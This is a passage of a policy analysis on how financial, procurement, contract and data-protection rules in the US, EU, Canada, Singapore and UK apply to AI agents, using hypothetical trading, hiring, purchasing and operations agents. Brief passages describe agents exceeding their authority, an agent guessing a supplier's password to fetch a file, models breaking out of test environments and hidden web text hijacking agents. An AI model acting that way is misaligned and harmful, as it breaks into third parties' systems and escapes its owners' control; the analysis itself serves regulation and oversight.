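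The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading and has had a market access rule since 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have checks, under their direct and exclusive control, that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The chief executive must certify each year that these checks comply with the rule. The rule applies equally to orders from a person, a script or an agent.

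The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty router at Knight sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and in 2013 it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case. The case rested on Knight's inadequate controls over the orders it sent, so nobody had to decide whether the router was "smart" or what its goal had been.

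The American approach is the simplest to apply to the trading agent. All three versions end in an order that passes through a broker's controls, so there is no reason to disguise an order as a suggestion. But the market access rule protects against orders that are too large, duplicated or obviously mispriced, and offers much less protection against a bad strategy carried out correctly.

### FINRA and customers who bring their own agents

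The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has begun to discuss agents by name. Its main statement, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by the FINRA executive Ruppert, lists six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. The law firm Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates the statement to 27 January. One of the six types is the "trade execution agent", which analyses market conditions, generates trading strategies and executes transactions.

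Ruppert describes agents as systems that act "without predefined rules or logic programming". EU law's reference to pre-determined parameters seems to fit this description poorly. He states that his post creates no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules are meant to be technology neutral, so the difference has no legal effect in the United States. The risks he names include agents that exceed their authority, chains of reasoning that are hard to audit, and badly designed reward functions that lead an agent to harm investors or markets. *GenAI*, in FINRA's annual oversight report, suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, where to put human oversight and how to restrict what the agent can do. These suggestions are much less specific than RTS 6.

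An existing FINRA rule may be awkward to apply when an AI agent devises a trading strategy. Since 2017, the rule has required people at brokerage firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares to register as securities traders. The obvious person to register is the employee who configured the agent, but she may learn of the strategy only from the log.

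Brokers' customers have also started to use their own AI agents. According to Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the American brokerage app Robinhood let customers connect agents to their accounts less than a month before seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC about the practice. In the letter, dated 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues write that platforms disclaim any responsibility to supervise, monitor or audit these agents. They ask whether a customer's choice to use an agent reduces the broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents will act on false information or social media rumours. The SEC does not appear to have answered publicly.

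A disclaimer cannot remove the broker's duties under the market access rule, so an order for far more shares than the customer can afford should still fail. It is harder to protect the customer from an order they can afford but would never have chosen. Many rules that protect small investors apply when a broker recommends an investment, but here the recommendation comes from software the broker did not supply.

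Foster and Sherman also worry that agents trained on similar data might all react to the same news the same way and worsen price swings. Neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 deals well with this risk. Both require each firm to control its own orders, and ten thousand small orders from different customers' agents could all be within their limits.

### Bank guidance without agents

Large banks run trading desks too, and American bank regulators have long told them how to check the models they rely on. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, including AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with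 no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of a typical trading agent. If the agent uses a conventional statistical model to forecast a price, the guidance covers that model. It does not cover the language model that reads the news and decides whether to run the forecast and how to use it, even though a mistake there could cost the bank just as much.

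The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because the guidance is not enforceable for any kind of model and, under the footnote, banks should use their general risk management for whatever it leaves out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

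By the autumn, the OCC had gone further on its own with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers banks' use of AI in general, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order, but it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that examiners may classify risk by the consequences of a failure, the "transfer of agency" to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments or trades might therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. An examiner could also expect tighter controls on an agent that trades alone than on one that fills in an order and waits for a trader to approve it, whereas ESMA puts both in the same category. The framework is only guidance, however, and imposes no fixed duties like those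 in RTS 6.

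## What governments buy and use: procurement and public-sector rules

A government has more direct control over the AI agents it buys or uses than financial regulators have over other people's software. It can put conditions in the contract, which bind the supplier even where no statute applies, and it can order its own departments to test the software and list it in a public inventory. Neither step needs a new law, so purchasing rules can cover systems that general laws on automated decisions leave out.

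### The US federal test for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued the basic AI rules for American federal agencies in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, governs how they buy it. Neither mentions AI agents, and OMB does not appear to have replaced either one.

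M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence act, whose list of examples includes an "intelligent software agent". OMB adds that no system is too simple to count because of its model type or number of parameters. A credit scorecard with weights fitted by regression therefore probably qualifies, without the argument about inference that has occupied European banks. But OMB excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as a scripted office bot or a benefits formula like Idaho's.

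An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition, so M-25-21 still covers the same systems.

Most of the duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas:

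- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

This list is much broader than Colorado's because it includes harm to organisations and infrastructure as well as decisions about individuals. If the operations agent runs a government hospital's servers, its use is high-impact because deleted files could endanger patients, even though the agent makes no decisions about them. The purchasing agent normally falls outside the test when it orders office chairs, because a supplier that loses the order loses a sale rather than access to a government service.

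The phrase "decisions or actions" also suits agents, as it does in Colorado's law. OMB recognises that an action may not be obvious, for example when software "silently declines to take an action". The hiring agent does this if it works down a list of candidates and stops once it has filled eight interview slots.

The memos are less clear about how much the output must count. M-25-21 requires it to be "a principal basis" for a decision, which allows for several, but M-25-22 repeats the definition with "the primary basis", which allows only one. The difference looks like a drafting slip, and M-25-21 should prevail because M-25-22 refers to it for the meaning of the term. A purchasing official who reads only M-25-22 could still apply too narrow a test.

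### What follows from the label

An agency must test high-impact AI and write an impact assessment before using it. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this. An agency must stop any use that does not comply.

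M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable" for the use, but does not require a person to approve every action. OMB's example of a case where approval isn't needed is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Where practicable, the agency must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. For the operations agent, that might be a backup the agent cannot delete.

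Small, temporary pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the officer can waive individual requirements after a written risk assessment. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including screening job applicants, detecting benefit fraud and deciding on loans. An agency that disagrees has to document its reasons and publish a summary of them, whereas a New York employer that decides its hiring software is exempt doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

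### When a reviewer supplies the reasons

OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but a human reviewer's work can still affect whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to federal agencies, explains how. OPM, which oversees federal hiring, treats OMB's M-25-21 as controlling and offers its own reading of it.

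In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result as her own. The review matters because the official's own judgment then justifies the decision; review by itself does not exempt the software. OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal", so clicking an approval button is not enough.

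Suppose a federal agency uses software to check whether job applicants meet the minimum qualifications. The software reports that one applicant has two years' experience instead of the required three, and links to the relevant page of his résumé. If an official reads the whole application, reaches the same conclusion and records why, the use is probably not high-impact. OPM would treat it as high-impact if her note merely repeated the software's explanation.

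The hiring agent would have trouble meeting this standard. No official would have reviewed the 37 candidates it dropped in the warehouse example, so its selection would be the principal basis for rejecting them.

OPM's standard resembles California's conditions for human involvement but is stricter about records. It also expects that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents alone. That is hard to know once the official has seen the AI's answer. An agency could test it by giving officials a sample of cases without the AI's output and comparing the results. OPM asks for sampling to establish the AI's accuracy, not the reviewer's independence.

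OPM also has a stake in how the rule is interpreted. It opens its memorandum by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, and it plans to add AI features to its own recruitment tools, including the USAJOBS website. It treats even software that scores and ranks candidates as typically not high-impact if certain conditions are met, including that an official reviews and certifies the results. This reading is generous because the rule presumes such uses are high-impact, though an agency relying on it must still document its determination.

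### Canada's impact levels and Europe's model clauses

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, has a lower threshold. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of an official making an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies whether or not the technology's output was a principal basis for the decision. The techniques it covers include rules-based systems, so it would cover a formula like Idaho's.

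Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each automated decision system at one of four levels. Effects at level I are minor and easy to reverse, while those at level IV are irreversible. Higher levels carry more duties, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

The directive's broad threshold is tolerable because its duties are graded, so a tool that helps with small decisions faces only light requirements. New York's task force proposed a similar ranking in 2019, but the directive attaches fixed legal consequences to each level. The directive still applies only where there is an administrative decision. It fits the scoring tool well but would normally leave out the operations agent, which the American test covers when the agent runs a hospital's servers.

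In Europe, public buyers can use voluntary model contractual clauses, updated in March 2025 to match the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other AI. The clauses are useful now because the Act's own duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III do not apply until December 2027. A city that buys the hiring agent before then can still require risk management, records and human oversight in the contract. It could also use the light version for the purchasing agent, which is not on the high-risk list. However, only the buyer can enforce these terms, and a city in a hurry to deploy the software may not insist on them.

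### Buying an agent under M-25-22

American agencies have less choice, because M-25-22 makes many purchasing steps compulsory. An agency planning to buy an AI system must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and initially judge whether any will be high-impact. It must test competing products as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep monitoring the product's performance and risks, and must ban the supplier from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent.

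For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, and the supplier should not be able to see that data. This works well for the scoring tool, because the agency can run a thousand old applications through it and compare the scores with known results. But to test the purchasing agent, an agency would have to build a mock office with a budget, an inbox and some invented suppliers, perhaps including one that sends a fraudulent invoice. OMB takes a step toward this kind of test by advising agencies to seek demonstrations that closely reflect real working conditions.

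M-25-22 does not set spending limits for agents, list the tools they may use or specify when they must stop for approval, so an agency has to write these terms into its own contract. For the purchasing agent, the contract might allow orders of up to $5,000 from approved suppliers, require an official's approval above that amount, and require a log of every offer the agent makes. OMB encourages contracts based on measurable performance, so nothing prevents such terms, but a busy contracting office may not think of them.

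M-25-22 also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as an AI purchasing agent that a consultancy uses to book hotels while working for an agency. But OMB tells agencies to consider whether to require contractors to disclose such use.

### A contract clause that names agentic systems

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing contracts for the federal government, has gone further with a standard clause on large language models. GSA took three attempts to decide which products the clause should cover. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the second, published in June. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases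 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the final text, which took effect on 19 October.

| Version | When the clause applies | Office software with built-in AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A contractor provides or uses AI capabilities under a GSA contract | Probably outside, because the draft borrowed a statutory definition that excludes common commercial products |
| June 2026 | A language model processes government data | Expressly outside, if it is a common commercial product such as a word processor |
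| October 2026 | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model | Expressly inside, if the language model is a material feature |

The final clause is unusual in naming agentic systems alongside chatbots and "LLM-enabled" document and productivity tools. Naming agents has little effect of its own, because the duties depend on the flow of government data, not on how independently the software acts. The same duties apply to an agent with permission to delete government files as to a chatbot that summarises them.

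According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required the model to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output and make that record auditable, including for "agentic processes". A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so a log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence, though less readable.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes provisions that would help an agency with a misbehaving agent. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problem. The contractor has seven calendar days to report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness.

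Under the clause, subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data, a principle the chipmaker Nvidia had urged GSA to adopt. If a company sells an agent built on another firm's model and runs a copy of that model on its own servers, the model's developer never receives the data. The developer may therefore have no duties under the clause, even if a flaw in its model causes the agent's mistakes. The seller remains responsible for the contract but may be unable to correct the flaw.

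GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of commercial contracts in November.

### An agent that arrives as an update

Purchasing rules work less well when a supplier adds new capabilities to software a government already uses. Suppose a federal department has licensed an office suite since 2024, and the supplier's update adds an agent that can read staff email, open shared files, fill in forms and send messages. The department now has the agent without having held a competition or signed anything new.

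M-25-22 may not apply yet. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and older contracts only once an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. A department halfway through a five-year licence with no such options could use the agent for years before the purchasing duties begin.

Even at renewal, the suite may be exempt as a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. OMB tells agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. An office suite easily meets both criteria. But OMB's examples of embedded AI are suggesting text and correcting spelling, which are much more limited than sending email in an official's name. OMB also says that a word processor used mainly for its AI would probably not be exempt.

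The exemption therefore depends partly on how the supplier packages its products. If the supplier sells the agent as a separate add-on, AI is the product's main purpose and M-25-22 should apply. If the supplier bundles the same agent into the suite at no extra charge, the department can argue that it has bought a word processor and that the exemption applies. Bundling is at least as risky, and arguably more so, because every employee receives the agent whether or not anyone has considered what it should be allowed to do.

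OMB recognized part of this problem in M-25-22, which advises agencies to consider requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The memorandum describes this notice as "required" by an earlier section, but that section covers a shared library of best practices, and the notice provision's operative words are only "should consider". A department that did not ask for notice in 2024 therefore has no claim to it under the memorandum.

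GSA's clause helps if the department's contract includes it. The update would probably make the language model a material feature, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms that an employee accepts by clicking "agree". However, the duty to report changes suits this case poorly, because a new agent could perform very well and leave every existing guardrail in place, and the supplier could then say that it has nothing to report. The June draft's rule was more suitable because it required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as a new model.

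M-25-21 offers the strongest protection because it applies to the use of AI, however the agency obtained it. Its definition of "AI system" also excludes common commercial products, but its scope provisions refer to "AI" and to any functionality that relies on it. On that wording, the exclusion does not exempt the department from the duties for high-impact uses. If an employee tells the new agent to sort 400 applications for a federal housing loan and reject the weak ones, the use is presumed to be high-impact, and the department should have tested it and assessed its impact first.

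One typed instruction has created the high-impact use, and the people responsible for AI may not know about it. OMB requires a new assessment after a "significant modification", including a significant change in the context or purpose of use, but a department that never assessed its word processor has no assessment to update. The safest course is to switch the agent off when it arrives and then approve its uses one at a time. Few of the people who wanted the agent will like this limit, because its main attraction is that it can do whatever they ask.

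Agencies must also list their AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. This requirement suits software with one purpose better than an agent whose task changes with each request. A department could list its agent's use as "general office assistance", which would accurately describe most of its work but omit an occasion when it rejected loan applicants.

### California's inventory of high-risk systems

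California's experience suggests that agencies can overlook even software with a single, well-known purpose. A 2023 law, AB 302, requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies propose, develop, buy or use, according to the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026). Like New York City's hiring law, the statute covers computational processes that issue "simplified output". A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

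The news site CalMatters (2025) reported in *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* that nearly 200 state bodies answered the department's survey and none declared a high-risk system. Its journalists found counter-examples. The corrections department had reported using software to predict how people would behave after release, and the employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people over Christmas 2020.

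The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, replied that his department did not know which algorithms agencies were using and had only reported what the agencies told it. The first inventory therefore recorded agencies' own assessments of their software.

A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) listed six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. Three of the eight assess people's needs for rehabilitation, three are for education, one detects unemployment insurance fraud and one examines images of cannabis packaging. Six more agencies had reported high-risk systems but withdrew those reports after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition.

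Some of the newly declared systems had been in use for years. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade to give prisoners recidivism scores. COMPAS scores people in the criminal justice system, so it clearly fits the statute's definition, and the definition can't explain why the first inventory omitted it. The omission probably happened because each agency classified its own systems and nobody checked the answers against contracts or budgets.

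The law's definition may well leave out general-purpose software. LAist points out that the new inventory does not mention California State University's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT. A chatbot that mostly produces text may not issue "simplified output", and the same would be true of an office agent until an employee asked it to choose between people. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California, although courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos. CalMatters has started compiling its own inventory of the systems that state and local agencies use.

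## Rules and proposals that define AI agents by name

An inventory of decision systems can easily miss an office agent whose task changes with every request. A law could address this by defining agents and attaching duties to the definition. American contract law has had a defined term for software agents since 1999, but uses it only to decide whether a computer's actions can bind the person who uses it. Several newer definitions come from regulators' guidance and consultations, which describe risks and suggest precautions without creating new duties.

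### Electronic agents in contract law

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute for American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual".

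The drafters' examples are a bookseller whose website takes and confirms orders, and a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. *Automated transaction*, the West Virginia Legislature's enactment of the rule, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. If the purchasing agent orders 200 chairs and the supplier's software accepts, the two companies have a contract, even if no employee of either hears of it until the chairs arrive. Human sign-off makes little difference here, because a manager who approves the order has agreed to it herself and the company still has a contract.

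The technique doesn't matter either. A script that reorders paper when stocks run low is as much an electronic agent as a program that runs on a language model. But UETA applies only to transactions between two or more persons. The operations agent makes a contract when it rents another server from the cloud company, but UETA doesn't apply when the agent deletes its owner's files.

The drafters justified the rule by comparing an electronic agent to a tool, which has "no independent volition", so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They assumed the program could act only within its preset programming. But they also foresaw software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition to suit it. This seems a weak basis for a company to argue that an agent which devises its own plans is no longer a tool, because the company chose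 to send the agent out to buy things and the supplier cannot see what instructions it had.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, uses the term "automated system" for a computer system that can carry out actions without a person necessarily reviewing them or stepping in. The system may be "deterministic or non-deterministic", so the definition expressly includes software that gives different answers to the same input. A UNCITRAL working paper explains the concern behind the model law, which is that when a system operates autonomously, its actions may be hard to explain or to trace to the will of any particular party.

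Under the model law, there is no need to search for a will. An action by the system counts as that of the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. So if the purchasing agent orders 20,000 chairs instead of 200, the order is still the company's.

Countries can soften this result by enacting an optional article. Under it, the supplier can't rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A supplier that sold the same office 200 chairs last year would have trouble enforcing an order for 20,000. If the agent had paid 8 percent too much, the supplier could probably keep the money, because nothing about the price suggested a mistake. The article is harder to apply when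 the supplier's own agent accepted the order and no employee saw it, because a court would have to decide whether the supplier should have set up its software to detect unexpected orders.

The model law takes effect only where a country enacts it, and it does not affect other rules on how people design or operate automated systems. Neither the model law nor UETA requires anyone to test or monitor an agent.

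### Singapore, NIST and the UK regulator

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that build or buy agents. Although the framework is voluntary, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. IMDA says there is no consensus on what an agent is. It focuses on agents that run on language models, while noting that others use fixed rules or different kinds of neural network.

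IMDA's distinction between two properties of an agent is more useful than its general definition. The "action-space" is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. "Autonomy" is the degree to which the agent can decide when and how to act. An owner can change either one separately. The operations agent could damage almost nothing if it had read-only access to the company's logs, however freely it could plan. With permission to delete files, it could do serious harm just by following a detailed written procedure that contained a mistake.

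For high-stakes or irreversible actions, IMDA recommends human approval and regular audits of whether the approvers are still effective. This is more specific than the "human review" found in many statutes. The operations agent, for example, might restart a server on its own but need approval to delete a database. IMDA also lists biased supplier selection as a possible harm, so its guidance is relevant to the purchasing agent, which most laws on automated decisions ignore. An update in May added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, other companies' agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Darous reports that more than 60 organisations had sent comments.

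NIST, the US standards institute, defines agents more narrowly. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. NIST asked for evidence only about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots not set up to act autonomously, including those that look up documents before answering.

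The phrase about persistent changes would be worth borrowing for a statute. It separates a hiring agent that sends an email from an assistant that drafts one for a recruiter to send, and an inspector could often apply it by checking the software's permissions. The reference to generative AI would be less useful, because it would exclude a trading agent that ran on a conventional statistical model, even though that agent could lose just as much money. The limit made sense for NIST, which was asking about weaknesses peculiar to machine learning models, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks the agent reading it, but that reason would not apply to a legislature worried about trading losses.

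Riggs, Hamin and colleagues at NIST have since summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduces a separate programme meant to help agents work securely for their users and with one another.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, presents its report on agentic AI as early thinking, not guidance. The report describes agentic AI as language models, or similar general-purpose models, connected to tools, databases and memory. Such systems are likely to show four capabilities "to some extent": perceiving varied inputs, planning, acting and learning. The ICO excludes narrow agents that cannot learn new approaches and chatbots without external tools, though it has seen some of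 those chatbots described as "AI agents".

In its summary, the ICO finds that an agent's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies. By this it largely means which data and tools the agent can reach and what controls its owner has put in place, so the finding is mostly compatible with the view of Nannini and colleagues that internal architecture hardly matters to an agent's legal position. An employer that connects the hiring agent to staff medical records creates a legal problem, whichever model the agent runs on. The ICO also warns against purposes so broad that they allow open-ended tasks. "Helping staff with their work" would be an example.

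According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, Britain has no legal definition of agentic AI, and an organisation's data protection duties arise because it handles personal data.

| Text | Operative phrase | Example inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | "without review or action by an individual" | A script that reorders paper | The scoring tool, which starts no transaction |
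| UNCITRAL model law | "capable of carrying out actions" | The purchasing agent | The operations agent, when it deletes its owner's files |
| IMDA | "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives" | The hiring agent | The scoring tool |
| NIST | "a range of discretionary actions" | The operations agent, if it runs on a generative model | A trading agent with no generative model |
| ICO | "autonomously pursue goals" | An office agent that works out its own approach | A chatbot with no external tools |

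### Liability for unintended actions

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act, proposed in Congress, would go well beyond guidance by regulating frontier AI, the most capable models. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

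*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a later discussion draft that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would not depend on whether a product is called an agent, but in practice it would mostly concern agents, because a model needs some means of acting to do anything to a third party.

Much would depend on whose intention counts. Suppose an employee tells the operations agent to recover a missing file "whatever it takes", and the agent guesses a supplier's password and copies the file from the supplier's server. Neither the employee nor the model's developer intended a break-in, so the supplier would have a good claim against the developer. If the employee had ordered the break-in, the developer could argue that the action was intended, though by the employee. It would also matter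 who counts as a "third party". A company whose own agent deletes its files is the developer's customer, or a customer's customer, so it might have to rely on its contracts instead.

UNCITRAL's model law makes the user responsible for an agent's unexpected action, whereas this proposal would make the developer responsible. The two rules are compatible because they protect different people. The model law protects people such as a chair supplier who has relied on a buyer's order. The proposal would protect people such as the victim of a break-in, who has not relied on anyone and is less able than the developer to make the model safer. However, the agent's owner could also have prevented the break-in by limiting the agent's access, and would have less reason to do so if only the developer had to pay.

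Hashim and colleagues report that most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Neither this proposal nor Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is law. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

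### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no definition puts a purchasing agent with a $50 limit in the same category as an operations agent that can erase a hospital's records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade agents on four measures, all of which appear in the ICO's report. Autonomy is how little human input the system needs. Efficacy is the system's ability to affect the world. Goal complexity ranges from a simple goal with a simple solution to competing goals that require many subtasks. Generality is the ability to work across different roles and kinds of task.

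Rough scores for two of the example systems might look like this.

| Measure | Scoring tool | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low: it calculates unaided, but a recruiter decides what happens next | High: it acts without waiting for an engineer |
| Efficacy | Low: it can only display a number | High: it can delete files and stop services |
| Goal complexity | Low: it performs one fixed calculation | Medium: it has to balance speed, cost and reliability |
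| Generality | Low: it rates job applications | Medium: it handles many tasks, all within one company's cloud |

The scoring tool ranks lowest on every measure, yet the EU classifies it as high-risk because it can deprive people of a job. The measures describe how much a system can do but not whom it affects. They could supplement a list of sensitive uses but would be a poor replacement for one.

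A law could also use the scores to divide responsibility, holding the owner responsible for permissions and the developer for capabilities. The owner can lower the operations agent's autonomy and efficacy in an afternoon by removing its permission to delete files and requiring approval for its other actions. Goal complexity and generality depend more on the underlying model, which the owner usually can't change. The law would have to deal separately with an agent that gets around its permissions.

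Feng and colleagues (2025) grade autonomy alone, by the role left to the user, in the scale that runs from operator to observer. IMDA cites their work for a similar scale with four steps. Applied to the purchasing agent, it would run roughly as follows:

- The agent proposes each step, and a manager directs and approves all of them.
- The agent and the manager work together, and the agent asks before every payment.
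- The agent buys on its own, and asks only when an order exceeds a set amount.
- The agent buys without asking, and the manager may check the log afterwards.

A legislature could turn such a scale into a threshold, for instance by requiring a complete log wherever the user only observes. But the user's role can differ from one action to the next. The purchasing agent might negotiate unobserved but need permission to pay. A manager who approves everything unread is formally an approver but barely observes what the agent does. The scale also depends on each agent having a person in charge. In one common arrangement that IMDA describes, a supervising agent coordinates several specialised ones, and the specialised agents may have no human user.

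### Arguments for a separate category

Agents can do harm by acting, but much of the law on automation applies only to decisions about people. The Frontier Model Forum told NIST in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that greater autonomy and tool use increase the potential scope and impact of security errors. Another response, *Agent Security RFI*, contrasts traditional software, which executes predefined instructions, with agents that select their own actions. Organisations therefore have to trust an agent's judgment as well as its execution.

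One objection to rules specifically for AI agents is that ordinary software also acts. Knight Capital's faulty router caused damage without any AI agent. If the danger lies in the power to send orders or delete files, a rule should apply to any software with that power. This argument is persuasive for limits and emergency stops but less so for testing, because a conventional script has fixed instructions to examine, while an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody thought to test.

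A different argument concerns delegation. The user states a goal, the agent picks the steps, and several companies may have built parts of the agent. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse, and the ICO expects it to be difficult to work out who is responsible for personal data along the supply chain. UETA has already dealt with delegation to machines for a quarter of a century by holding the user to the contract. This works well between a buyer and a seller, but it doesn't help people outside the contract or settle how the model's developer, the agent's seller and the user should share a loss.

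Agents also affect one another. In IMDA's example, one agent generates a false inventory figure, and the agents that receive it order far too much or too little stock. IMDA adds that agents may compete or coordinate in ways nobody intended. A legal category for individual agents would do little about this, since each agent could comply with every rule and the group could still cause harm. Regulators would need rules for how agents interact, such as checks on the data passed between them or limits on their combined orders.

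### Arguments against, and some replies

NIST's test of persistent changes would give a category of AI agents a reasonably firm core, but critics can object that the category's boundary is unclear. IMDA found no consensus on the term, and the ICO's four capabilities come in degrees. A word processor with a button for sending emails might count as an agent until someone switches the feature off. The EU's definition of an AI system is hardly clearer, as the dispute over credit scorecards shows, but most software still falls plainly inside or outside it.

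Some definitions are more likely to become obsolete than others. IMDA had to revise its framework after four months, and it can do that far more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. A definition that requires a generative model may age badly. UETA's has lasted because it describes what a program does without a person, and it still fits a purchasing agent that runs on a language model. But that approach also makes the definition too broad for a law with heavier duties, which could not treat every automatic order for paper as an agent's work.

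Sellers might also relabel their products. The word "agent" now helps sell software, which may be why some companies apply it to plain chatbots. If it brought legal duties, the same companies might switch to "assistant" or "workflow automation", or add an approval button and say that a person is in charge. A test based on a product's permissions and logs would still apply after a change of name. An approval button would be harder to address, unless the law disregards approval, as ESMA does for trading orders.

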